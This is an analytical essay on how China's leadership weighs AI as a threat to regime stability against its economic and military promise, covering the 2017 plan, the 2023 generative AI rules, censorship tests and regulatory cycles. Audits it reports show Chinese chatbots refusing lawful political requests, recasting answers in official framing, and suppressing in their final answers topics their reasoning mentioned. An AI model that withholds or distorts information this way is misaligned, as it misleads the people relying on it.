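# Does Beijing see AI chiefly as a threat to regime stability or as an opportunity?

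## What is the dispute, and what does Beijing hope to gain from AI?

China is a one-party state and, with the United States, one of the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). "Beijing" is shorthand for its central leadership, meaning the top of the Chinese Communist Party and the state bodies that carry out Party policy. Since July 2017, when the State Council (China's cabinet) published a national AI plan, Beijing has wanted AI to make the country richer and more powerful without ever endangering regime stability. Regime stability means the Party's continued hold on power, free of organised challenge or serious unrest. Analysts disagree about which aim takes priority when officials write rules, spend money or punish a company, and about whether the two aims conflict.

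### Two readings

On one reading, Beijing sees AI chiefly as a threat to Party rule. The Party keeps power in part through information control, the censorship and guidance of what people in China can read, see and say. AI threatens that control because a recommendation algorithm can replace the officially approved top story with whatever a user likes to click on, and a chatbot composes sentences that no censor has read in advance. Faster growth would not help leaders who had lost power, so on this view they will accept almost any economic loss to keep such systems under control. There is some evidence for this reading. The internet regulator, rather than an industry ministry, has led the drafting of China's AI rules. Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan, in a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, judged that the years 2020 to 2022 had established "content control as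 the paramount priority in China's approach to AI governance".

On the other reading, Beijing puts growth and national power first. China's leaders have long practice at censorship and can extend it to a new medium with manageable difficulty, whereas they might never catch up if they missed a generation of technology. A government may take easy precautions against a risk that it does not rank highest, so the existence of censorship rules is weak evidence that Beijing sees AI chiefly as a threat. Officials also eased controls when those controls became economically costly. Singer and Sheehan wrote in the same Carnegie Endowment paper that, after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the Party recognised that "economic recovery was more critical than ideological purity". Both sides can quote them because they think Beijing's priority changes with circumstances.

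Most of what Beijing does is consistent with seeing AI chiefly as a threat or chiefly as an opportunity. Its leaders would fund AI even if they feared it, if only to keep up with a rival, and they would censor it even if they were enthusiastic about it. The useful evidence comes from cases where officials have to choose between controlling AI and developing it, such as when a rule would keep a product off the market or a penalty would cripple a successful firm.

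Even that evidence has a limit, because growth itself helps to keep the Party in power. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, wrote in his 2024 essay *China's AI Implementation Gap* that high growth rates support the Party's "performance legitimacy", its claim to rule based on the results it delivers. A concession to industry may therefore come from worry about the regime. Watching which goal gives way can show which consideration steers policy, but not what the leaders ultimately want.

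### Who makes the policy, and the formula they use

Several bodies matter, and each has its own business to mind.

- The Politburo, the Party's committee of about two dozen senior leaders under Xi Jinping, sets the overall direction.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, enforces content rules and led the drafting of the AI regulations.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, steers investment and gained a coordinating role in AI policy after ChatGPT.
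- The Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, hunts for spies, leaks of secrets and political subversion.

In 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology led AI policy, and the CAC was marginal. CAC rules focus on content because that is the agency's job, and NDRC notices focus on investment for a similar reason. Neither directly shows how the Politburo ranks AI's threat to stability against its opportunities.

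The bodies share the formula that China must coordinate "development and security", pursuing growth and guarding against threats together. The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety. It covers a crash in a driverless car, a data leak, a subversive essay and an AI system that its operators can no longer stop, so an official who promises *anquan* in AI may mean any of these. The formula doesn't rank development and security, and skilled users can make it favor one over the other. Singer and Sheehan quote a saying common in Party circles, that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security, which uses the need for security to argue for development.

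### What the 2017 plan asked for

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, translated by four specialists on Chinese technology policy in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), is the fullest early statement of Beijing's hopes for AI. The drafters called AI a "new engine of economic development" and a "new focus of international competition". They wanted the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan in output by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030, with related industries reaching 1 trillion, 5 trillion and 10 trillion yuan by the same dates. By 2030 China was to be "the world's primary AI innovation center". Their reasons were partly defensive, because growth had slowed and the population was ageing, and they hoped AI would help bring decades of further prosperity.

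In a separate chapter on military strength, the State Council told the armed forces and research institutes, universities and companies to share AI work with each other. It also asked for AI that would support command decisions, war-gaming and defence equipment.

The 2017 plan also covers "social governance", an official term that includes courts, city management, public services and policing. It says AI could detect and forecast threats to public security and "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner", and would thereby play "an irreplaceable role in effectively maintaining social stability". It also calls for video analysis, biometric identification, "intelligent security and police products", and platforms for counter-terrorism and criminal investigation. So in 2017 Beijing expected AI to help maintain stability as well as bring economic gains.

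The plan's next paragraph covers risk, and it also lists social stability among the things on which AI would have "far-reaching effects". The drafters were thinking mainly of jobs. They told officials to watch employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term, and the paragraph does not mention chatbots that might say something forbidden.

The amount of space the plan gives each goal is a poor guide to what leaders would defend under pressure, because national plans of this kind collect the wishes of many ministries. The economic passages are longer and contain the numbers, while policing shares a chapter with elder care, smart courts and food safety. The plan also did not start China's AI industry. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) pointed out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that the big technology companies had invested heavily well before the government set any targets.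 The plan is good evidence that Beijing wanted economic growth, weapons and public order from AI, and that in 2017 its drafters saw little need to choose among them.

### Facial recognition and unrest

The best evidence on whether AI has brought the stability Beijing hoped for comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of facial recognition in China's prefectures, the level of government below the province. The four economists used a global database of news reports to identify 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020, counting protests, political demands and threats. They also searched almost three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 and matched them to 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial-recognition AI, which gave them 28,023 contracts with police and other public security agencies.

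Their first test was whether unrest leads to purchases. In simplified form, they estimated

*police AI purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + controls*

where the prefecture effect absorbs whatever is permanently different about a place, and the quarter effect absorbs whatever happened across China at the time. The controls covered local income, population and government revenue. The coefficient β came out at about 0.20: a rise in unrest of one standard deviation (a measure of its usual spread) went with a rise in purchases of about a fifth of a standard deviation in the following quarter. Most of the increase came just after the unrest, with little before it. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

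Unrest and purchases might still share a hidden cause, so the economists looked for unrest triggered by chance events. They used a statistical routine to select the best predictors of local unrest from 18 weather measures, combined with each other and with whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China that day. Using only the unrest predicted this way, they got a larger estimate, between 0.35 and 0.38. Weather on its own predicted little, so the method depends on combining local weather, such as a thunderstorm, with unrest elsewhere in the country on the same day.

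Whether the purchases reduce unrest is harder to establish, because restive places buy more of the technology. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at conditions that usually bring people onto the streets, and found that they do so less in places where the police already own more AI. An extra standard deviation of past purchases cut the effect of such conditions by about a quarter, and purchases of AI and cameras together cut it by half or more. Cameras without the AI had no such effect, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools or public banks. This is the weakest of the results. In the baseline estimate, the quarter reduction passes only the loosest conventional test of statistical significance, though it passes the usual one when the economists control for population.

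The suppliers gained as well. A firm that won its first police contract in a prefecture with recent above-median unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 48.6%, with about five of them for commercial customers. It was also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms that won non-police contracts in places with similar unrest, roughly a tripling of the odds. The economists found no sign that firms without contracts lost out.

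On this evidence, repression and innovation reinforced each other in at least one technology, which counts against the view that political control always slows growth. The study is less useful than it looks for the dispute over how the leadership ranks its priorities, because the economists did not observe motives. They call a contract "politically motivated" when it follows unrest, and they acknowledge that this is a proxy. Their main analysis covers only local government contracts, leaving out central and provincial ones. They took the premise that political control is a "paramount objective" of the Party from earlier scholarship, and their data do not test it. They also state that they are not claiming that China's stability rests mainly on AI, or that its AI industry rests mainly on repression.

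Facial recognition helps the police watch citizens, and it served both of Beijing's aims, so Beijing did not have to sacrifice one for the other. Chatbots are different because they converse with citizens, and their makers cannot fully foresee what they will write.

### Intelligentized warfare

Writers in the People's Liberation Army, the Party's armed force, use the term "intelligentized warfare" for combat in which AI helps to find targets, steers unmanned weapons and speeds up commanders' decisions. They expect it to replace today's warfare, which relies on networks and precision missiles, and China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as already on the horizon. These writings clearly show that the military sees AI as an opportunity. They are weak evidence of how the whole leadership ranks its aims, because military theorists write about winning wars and have no reason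 to weigh better weapons against looser controls on chatbots or faster economic growth. The leadership would also want such weapons whether it cared most about its own survival or about national power.

### The "AI superpower" story and Jeffrey Ding's reply

Abroad, the 2017 plan became famous for one line, the 2030 target, which Triolo and Goodrich called an "attention-grabbing goal". Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google's China business, gave the story of China's AI ambitions a label with his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019) described the "conventional wisdom" by July 2019 as the view that China was close to leading the world in AI, in an arms race with echoes of the Cold War. Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups had also jumped, from about 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. Fewer people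 quoted the drafters' admission in the same plan that China lacked major original results in theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

Ding (2018), then at Oxford, gave an early response in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, published that March. He disputed four "myths": that China's AI planning began with the plan, that Chinese AI was a top-down monolith, that China was winning the arms race, and that nobody there discussed AI ethics and safety. Against the first, he noted that Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the plan appeared. Against the second, he described agencies, companies, laboratories and local governments each pursuing their own interests.

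For the third, he built an index by estimating each country's share of the world total in four drivers of AI development (hardware, data, research and the commercial sector) and averaging the four shares.

| Share of world total, % | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Average | 17 | 33 |

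China scored about half as high as the United States on Ding's index and led only in data, which was measured by the number of mobile phone users. Some Chinese executives argued that data would outweigh everything else. Ding calculated that data would have to count more than four times as much as each of the other drivers for China to match the United States (his own figures imply a little over five). He called the index a first cut, and it now describes an earlier period. Singer and Sheehan say Chinese models reached the global frontier in early 2025, when the company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

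Ding later argued, in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, that economic leadership in an industrial revolution depends more on diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, than on its invention. This argument does not depend on who has the better model. In his account, the United States overtook Britain by using machine tools across almost every branch of industry, without needing to dominate the most important inventions in new sectors such as electricity and chemicals.

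Ding applied this to China and described an "implementation gap". Chinese laboratories had released more than 100 large language models in the first half of 2023, and some later ones beat Western rivals on certain tests, yet many companies did not really use them. He compared this with older technologies. China ranked 83rd in the world on an index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places behind the United States, and in 2018 American firms had adopted cloud computing at more than twice the Chinese rate. Part of the cause was political, because data rules and internet censorship had made cloud services harder for small businesses to use. He expected strict controls on the output of AI models to slow their spread too.

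He has repeated the argument since. In Good Authority's December podcast *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), he attributed technological leadership to diffusion rather than breakthroughs. In an early 2026 interview with the *South China Morning Post*, reposted in climateerinvest's *China vs. USA* (2026), he described the contest as a "diffusion marathon" that will run for decades.

Ding has written much less in these works about what China's leaders want most than about what China can do. In 2018 he called economic benefit "the primary, immediate driving force" behind China's development of AI, which loosely ranks the motives and favours the second reading. But he was explaining why China develops AI, before Beijing had regulated chatbots or cracked down on its technology companies, and in the same summary he drew attention to AI's "irreplaceable" role in social stability. In 2024 he described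 China as walking a "tightrope" between information control and unencumbered diffusion. This is a trade-off, and it leaves open which side the leaders would choose if they had to, so it does not place him in either camp.

### AI+

Beijing's policy has moved towards diffusion, the spread of AI through industry, science and public services. The national policy for this is called AI+ and is modelled on an earlier Internet+ campaign. In July 2025 Singer and Sheehan still described it as a "policy meme", a rallying cry with no plan of action. The State Council issued a plan the following month. According to CKGSB's *AI+* (2025), an interview published by a Beijing business school, the plan requires the integration of AI in six key areas by 2027 and a penetration rate above 70% for smart terminals and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), rising to above 90% by 2030. Digital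 Watch's *China's AI+ Economy*, a summary of a 2026 panel discussion, describes a shift from pursuing human-level general AI towards practical adoption.

Local governments carry out much of Beijing's AI policy. Liaoning, a province of old heavy industry, responded to Beijing's call by setting a target of 100 billion yuan for its AI industry by 2027. The city of Liuzhou put 200 million yuan into the robot maker UBTECH to bring its machines into local car supply chains. Harvard's D3 uses this case to show how central targets turn into local mandates. State money has also made up for a shortfall in venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups, which fell by almost half in the year to early 2025.

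AI+ is the clearest sign that Beijing still holds the hopes of 2017 and looks to AI for growth across the whole economy. It is uncertain whether AI+ will deliver that growth. Sheehan's *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* sets out both a bearish and a bullish case. A penetration rate measures how many people have the technology rather than what they produce with it.

In 2026, Singer argued in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that embedding AI everywhere could create huge growth but also accelerate social unrest. If a factory town met its AI+ target by cutting jobs, officials would face the employment problem they were told in 2017 to watch first.

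## What do the 2023 rules on generative AI show?

In the spring of 2023, Chinese companies were hurrying to build rivals to ChatGPT, and officials had to decide how much control over chatbots they would give up in order to have them. On 11 April the CAC published draft rules for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video, and asked for comments. In July the central government replaced the draft with the much looser *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August.

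### From the April draft to the July text

The draft's hardest requirement was that both the training data and a chatbot's output be "true and accurate", which Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, called "a potentially insurmountable hurdle". A language model learns from vast amounts of internet text, much of it wrong, and nobody can check it all or guarantee what the model will write. The final text asks companies only to take "effective measures" to improve the data and the output. Sun and Zeng, in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, describe this as a move from judging companies by their results to judging them by their conduct.

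The table sets out the main clauses. It draws on Sun and Zeng's comparison and two others from the same summer: Jia and Wang's *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known* (2023) and the Shanghai lawyers Cai and Zhu's *Comparative analysis of the ‘Interim Administrative Provisions on the Generative Artificial Intelligence Services’* (2023).

| Clause | CAC draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
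|---|---|---|
| Training data | Companies must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Companies must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Every public service, before launch | Services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" |
| Research and internal use | No exemption | Exempt if the mainland public has no access |
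| Real-name registration | Required | Clause deleted |
| Illegal output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report it; no three-month limit |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None of its own; penalties under other laws, or suspension |
| Issuing agencies | One, the CAC | Seven |
| Core socialist values | Required | Required |

The exemption for research and internal use probably mattered most to developers. A laboratory can train and test a model indefinitely, and a factory can run one for its own staff, without passing the checks required for a public chatbot. Sun and Zeng also cite an expert opinion on the CAC's WeChat account that supports companies supplying the technology to one another.

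Some of the other concessions were smaller than they look. Jia and Wang inferred from the deleted clause that people could now use chatbots anonymously. But the 2022 rules on synthetic content already required users to register under their real names, and Sheehan noted that those rules technically covered most generative AI. The final rules dropped the CAC's fines, but Article 21 provides for penalties under the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes. A regulator can also interpret "capacity for social mobilization" to cover almost any popular chatbot.

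Officials did not soften the political standard for what the public sees. Both the April draft and the final July text require generative AI to uphold core socialist values, the Party's official list of twelve, which regulators use as the standard for acceptable content. The final text forbids content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines "national unity and social stability". It applies this duty to users as well as to the companies that provide AI, while Sun and Zeng observe that the draft contained no obligations for users.

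Officials did relax the draft's political limits on training data. According to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, the draft would have required all training data to comply with information control. Early Chinese models drew on open models such as Meta's Llama, which had been trained on sites like Reddit and Wikipedia that carry material censored in China. Starting again without the wider internet would have delayed the companies by months.

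### Who wanted the changes?

Much of the pressure came from companies. Sun and Zeng name Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime, YITU, Megvii and CloudWalk among those who gave feedback, along with legal experts and research institutes tied to the industry ministry. Cai and Zhu say the CAC relaxed the "true and accurate" standard and some of the duties on personal information after commentators objected to them. Alice Zhu, a Hong Kong lawyer who has represented Alibaba, said in the report carried by The Star that some influential technology companies have successfully lobbied over draft policies.

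The evidence that lobbying caused the changes is circumstantial, and Sun and Zeng say only that the feedback appears to have influenced the text. The CAC approved the final version internally on 23 May, less than two weeks after comments closed, so it must have accepted the main objections quickly. Other parts of the government may also have pressed for changes. The six agencies that joined the CAC in issuing the rules included the NDRC and the ministries of science and industry, which have reasons to want a large AI sector. They also included the Ministry of Public Security, so the longer list of signatories wasn't purely a gain for those promoting growth.

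Chinese scholars had an argument for loosening the rules. Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, has invoked the Party's maxim that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University said in the same New York Times report that China does not want strict rules to damage companies' incentives to innovate.

Xi Jinping gave caution more weight in January 2026, when he told officials that China must not let AI "spiral out of control" and should act early to prevent problems. In the same speech he ranked AI with the steam engine and electricity, which shows that he still badly wants the technology.

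### The test before release

The Interim Measures contain little detail on how a security assessment works. That detail is in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, usually known as TC260-003. A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), succeeded it in November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba's cloud company and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft both, and DeepSeek helped draft the second. Zhang Linghan, a scholar who argues for development, is also a named drafter of both documents, which set out the censorship test.

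A company that wants to release a chatbot goes through roughly these steps.

1. It samples each source of training data, such as a website, before collecting from it. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, give the sample as 4,000 items. If more than 5% contain "illegal and unhealthy" information, the company may not use the source. It samples again after collection, then filters what it has kept.
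2. It builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and a library of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a study from a think tank in Bratislava. The risks range from inciting subversion to age discrimination and breaches of commercial rights.
3. It puts the questions to the model. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks.
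4. It checks that the model does not refuse too much. CEIAS gives the ceiling as 5% of harmless questions.
5. It submits its assessment to the CAC and registers. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had done so.

Jia and Wang noticed that the July text no longer explicitly required the assessment to come before launch. In practice, the assessment still comes first, and companies have had to wait for approval.

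The rules limit refusals. Otherwise, the easiest way to pass a censorship test would be to build a chatbot that declines to discuss anything difficult. A model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to draw out illegal content, but under the 2025 standard "all other questions shall be answered". Officials would not need this clause if they only wanted to keep chatbots quiet. The protection is fairly weak, though. CEIAS thinks companies most likely write the harmless test questions themselves, in which case a model can pass while still refusing innocent questions close to a sensitive subject.

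The 90% mark is also a compromise, since a model can fail one question in ten and still go on sale. On training data, however, the 2024 standard, TC260-003, reversed some of the concessions made in the July Interim Measures. The Interim Measures call for companies to improve their data, while TC260-003 requires them to screen it for political content. It also requires companies that build on someone else's model to use one already registered with the authorities, which excludes unregistered foreign models.

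Wong and Fedasiuk conclude that China has so far viewed model safety "first and foremost through the lens of regime security". Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, similarly calls information control "a core design requirement". Both are fair descriptions of what the tests look for, but they leave out how much failure the tests tolerate. That tolerance reflects Beijing's interest in development.

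### Does censorship hold Chinese models back?

Censorship could delay releases, distort answers or make models less capable overall. The evidence for these three effects differs a good deal, though people often treat them as one.

Delay is the best-documented burden of the rules, and it has probably shrunk. Sheehan (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that some companies at first waited several months for approval, while others looked at the requirements and turned to industrial uses of AI instead. He says enforcement has since become far more streamlined because regulators learned the technology through years of meetings with companies. Compliance is still a burden, however. When the model developer Zhipu applied to list its shares in Hong Kong, it warned investors about the cost of complying with half a dozen or more AI regulations and said it could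 not be sure that regulators would always find it compliant.

Distorted answers are easy to find. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics in 100 separate conversations each. They took the subjects from censored social media posts, blocked Wikipedia pages and Human Rights Watch reports. Asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%, while the five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

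The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weak engineering is an unlikely explanation. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model from before the Interim Measures took effect, refused least often. The rules may have increased refusals, but ChatGLM may also have differed because of its academic origins. Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown causation.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to identifying what triggers the models' refusals. The researchers wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the city names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China and 24% of the same requests set in a foreign country. They also refused help with organising people more often than help with expressing a view, even when the cause was pro-government (54% against 24%).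 This suggests that the refusals are aimed at people gathering for any cause, not only at criticism of the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors had the same priority.

Of the audits, this one best fits the view of AI as a threat to regime stability, but it has limits. American models also refused more often when the request concerned China (23% against none), and for the Chinese models this difference was much smaller when the researchers asked in Chinese. Refusals also depend on what companies guess a regulator will punish, and a cautious company may block more than Beijing wants. The Chinese models refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without trying to organise anyone.

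Refusal rates may be becoming a poor measure of censorship. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested nine models that can interpret pictures, using politically sensitive images and names. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals fell from 9.0% to 4.6%, while answers that advanced the official narrative rose from 4.8% to 33.0%. The exact figures are uncertain because an AI model did the scoring, human experts agreed only modestly on what counted as official framing, and the four Qwen models differ in size and design. But a test that limits refusals and forbids dissent would push developers to replace refusals with official framing, whether or not it caused this shift.

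The distortion also reaches subjects that have nothing to do with China. In April 2026 the CEIAS study asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. On sensitive topics such as press freedom, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 switched to Beijing's official positions in about one answer in three, and DeepSeek V3.2 in about one in four, whichever country the question concerned. Answers about food, geography and most economic and technological topics did not show this distortion, except when they concerned Taiwan. A foreign ministry would be foolish to rely on such a model for political analysis, but a company using one for help with its accounts may never notice the problem.

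The third drawback matters most for national power, because a government that wants AI in factories and laboratories needs models that are good at mathematics and programming. In June 2023 Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, an article in *Foreign Affairs*, that Chinese language models trailed American ones, relied heavily on foreign research and were further held back by political controls. They concluded that the United States could therefore regulate AI without giving China the lead. Three years later Sheehan gave Washington much the same advice for nearly the opposite reason. He wrote that China had "largely caught up" during four years under the world's most burdensome AI rules.

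Sheehan's evidence refutes the strong claim that heavy political regulation keeps a country away from the frontier. It can't show that regulation didn't hold Chinese models back, because nobody knows how good they would have been without it. He credits the catching up mainly to capital, research talent and computing power, and says American companies have since regained some of their advantage. When Toner, Xiao and Ding published their article in June 2023, only the CAC's draft was public. The July text exempted research and dropped the impossible standard for data, so Chinese companies caught up under lighter rules than those in the draft.

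Some evidence also suggests that censorship can suppress what a model says without removing what it has learned. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked DeepSeek-R1 to comment on 646 topics censored in China. On 72 of them, the reasoning that R1 writes out before answering mentioned the subject, but the final answer contained none of its keywords. Some censorship happens outside the model, where it doesn't affect the model's ability in mathematics. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) found that Moonshot blocked 55 of 200 requests critical of China before its Kimi K3 model could respond.

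None of these audits measures general ability. The CEIAS study describes the closest test, by the security company CrowdStrike. DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code about 19% of the time, and adding a politically sensitive detail, such as that the code was for use in Tibet, raised the likelihood of severe flaws by up to 50%. Political training may therefore also worsen ordinary work, at least in one model and with unusual prompts. To measure this effect properly, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the political screening and compare the results.

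The 2023 episode shows that officials were willing to bargain over data quality, research, deadlines and fines, but not over political content in public chatbots. It doesn't show how much they would give up to keep control of that content. Chinese companies managed to meet the political standard and still compete, so Beijing never had to choose between censorship and chatbot quality.

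## When has Beijing tightened its hold on AI firms, and when has it loosened it?

Between late 2020 and 2022, Beijing fined, investigated or reined in several of China's most successful technology companies. By July 2023 it was softening its chatbot rules after the same industry objected. Singer and Sheehan, in their July 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, attribute such swings to the leaders' confidence. They argue that leaders tighten control when Chinese technology looks strong and the economy is growing, and loosen it when they think China is behind. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang attributes the swings to the structure of the Chinese bureaucracy. Both accounts fit most of the history up to 2025, but they lead to different expectations about what came next.

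### Four periods

Singer and Sheehan divide the years since the 2017 plan as follows.

| Period | Economy | How Beijing saw Chinese AI | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Catching up | Subsidised AI and regulated it lightly |
| Early 2020 to late 2022 | Growth of 2.3% in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 | Level with the United States, or ahead, in key areas | Punished large platforms; wrote rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
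| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Growth of 3.1% in 2022, 5.4% in 2023 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Softened its rules and gave economic planners a bigger role |
| Since early 2025 | Sluggish | At the frontier, after DeepSeek-R1 | Courted AI companies and supervised them more closely |

Even in the permissive early years, officials intervened over content. In April 2018 the news app Toutiao was temporarily removed from Chinese app stores for circulating inappropriate material, as Zhang recounts in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its owner, ByteDance, blamed algorithms that recommended stories by popularity without judging their quality or truth. The authorities made the company add human oversight and bring its content into line with socialist values.

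The crackdown proper began in November 2020, when officials halted the share offering of Ant Group, Jack Ma's payments and lending company. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba, the online retailer Ma also founded, $2.8 billion. That July the authorities opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi, days after it listed its shares in the United States. Singer and Sheehan argue that the leaders thought China could withstand the crackdown because the economy had rebounded and Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition.

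The CAC became the dominant technology regulator in these years and wrote two sets of AI rules. The first, on recommendation algorithms, took effect in March 2022. It required platforms to spread "positive energy", and it led platforms to add an option to turn off personalised recommendations. The second, on deepfakes, took effect in January 2023. Many provisions were too vague to enforce, but the CAC gained a registry of algorithms that it later adapted for chatbots.

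ChatGPT then showed that China had fallen behind, just as the economy was faltering. Youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, after which the government temporarily stopped publishing the figure. American limits on chip exports, imposed in October 2022, appeared to threaten the survival of Chinese AI, though stockpiled chips and new ones that Nvidia designed to comply with the limits lessened the damage. Singer and Sheehan think the street protests against Covid lockdowns in November and December 2022 made economic recovery more urgent. If so, Beijing loosened its hold on companies partly to protect regime stability.

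In a podcast interview, Differentiated Understanding's *Matt Sheehan on China's AI Policies* (2026), Sheehan said he had heard that at some point in 2023 the top leaders decided AI policy needed more balance after three years under the CAC, which he called "kind of a bad cop", and asked the NDRC to coordinate the other ministries. The NDRC had signed none of the earlier AI regulations, but it signed the Interim Measures second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies. The order of signatures indicates rank in Chinese government. The CAC kept its authority over content, but new regulations also had to be assessed for their likely effect on the economy and business confidence.

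Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials may also have eased controls because they decided chatbots threatened information control less than they had feared. A chatbot answers one person at a time, so if it produces a forbidden account of the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, one user reads it, whereas a viral post can carry the same words to millions. This seems right to me for single answers, but it doesn't fit easily with the cycle of tightening and loosening.

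 If regulators relaxed because the danger had turned out to be smaller, the easing does not show that growth had overridden control.

### Zhang's pyramid

In *High wire*, a book on how China regulates its big technology companies, Zhang (2024) describes the system as hierarchical, volatile and fragile. She explained how these features connect when Hendrix (2024) interviewed her for *How China Regulates Tech*.

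China's regulatory system is a hierarchy, with policymakers at the top and regulators, companies and the public below them. Regulators answer to their superiors, so they watch for signs of what the leaders want. While the leaders favoured technology companies, regulators did very little, and for over a decade they let Alibaba and its rival Tencent buy other companies almost unchecked. When the leaders withdraw their support, regulators overreact, because each agency wants to show its loyalty.

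As a result, policy swings from neglect to crackdown. The outcome is fragile because sudden intervention frightens investors, and bad news moves slowly up the hierarchy and becomes less accurate along the way. By the time leaders understand the damage, it is severe, and they reverse course just as sharply.

Ant is her main example. It presented itself as a technology company, which let it avoid financial licensing requirements and brought a valuation about four times what a financial firm could expect. It was worth an estimated $320 billion, more than JPMorgan. Financial regulators feared a bubble. After Ma criticised them in a speech, they reported the matter to the top leadership, which concluded that the whole sector was slipping out of control. Other agencies then joined in. On Christmas Eve 2020 the competition regulator announced in a single sentence that it was investigating Alibaba,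 which lost more than $100 billion in market value on the next trading day. Alibaba's shares rose when the record fine came, because investors had feared worse. The crackdown cut the industry's market value by more than $1 trillion, according to The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, another interview with Zhang.

Zhang thinks the regulators acted mostly out of genuine worry about financial risk and market power, and partly for political reasons. If so, Beijing's best-known crackdown on its technology companies is weak evidence of how it sees AI.

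In her 2024 paper on AI, Zhang describes "strict information control juxtaposed with industry-friendly regulation". The state sets AI policy, but it also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it is reluctant to regulate them harshly. The CAC licensed 11 companies' services about two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect. Lawyers told Zhang that from late 2023 many companies only had to register with a local CAC office instead of obtaining a licence. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court granted copyright in an AI-generated image, and the judge later said the ruling would encourage people to use the technology. Zhang expected AI regulation to stay lax "until something really bad happened".

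### Where the accounts part

Singer and Sheehan argue that success can bring on a crackdown, so Beijing might tighten its hold without any accident. Zhang argues that leaders tighten control after harm has become too serious to ignore, and that they do it late and clumsily. The two accounts have different implications for the period after DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, when Chinese AI looked strong and nothing had gone badly wrong. Zhang's model implies continued leniency. Singer and Sheehan were less sure, because technological confidence had risen while the economy stayed weak, a combination they had not seen in the earlier periods.

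The history before 2025 isn't enough to settle the matter, because it contains only one full swing from crackdown to easing and Singer and Sheehan chose their periods in hindsight. Some of the dates also fit their account poorly. They start the crackdown in early 2020, the year with the lowest growth in their account, and the 8.4% growth in 2021 was a rebound from that low. Zhang dates the first clear signs of easing to early 2022, months before ChatGPT, so the shock of falling behind can't have started the easing. In the 2026 Differentiated Understanding interview, Sheehan himself treated everything from 2023 onwards as a single period of rebalancing, with no new era after DeepSeek.

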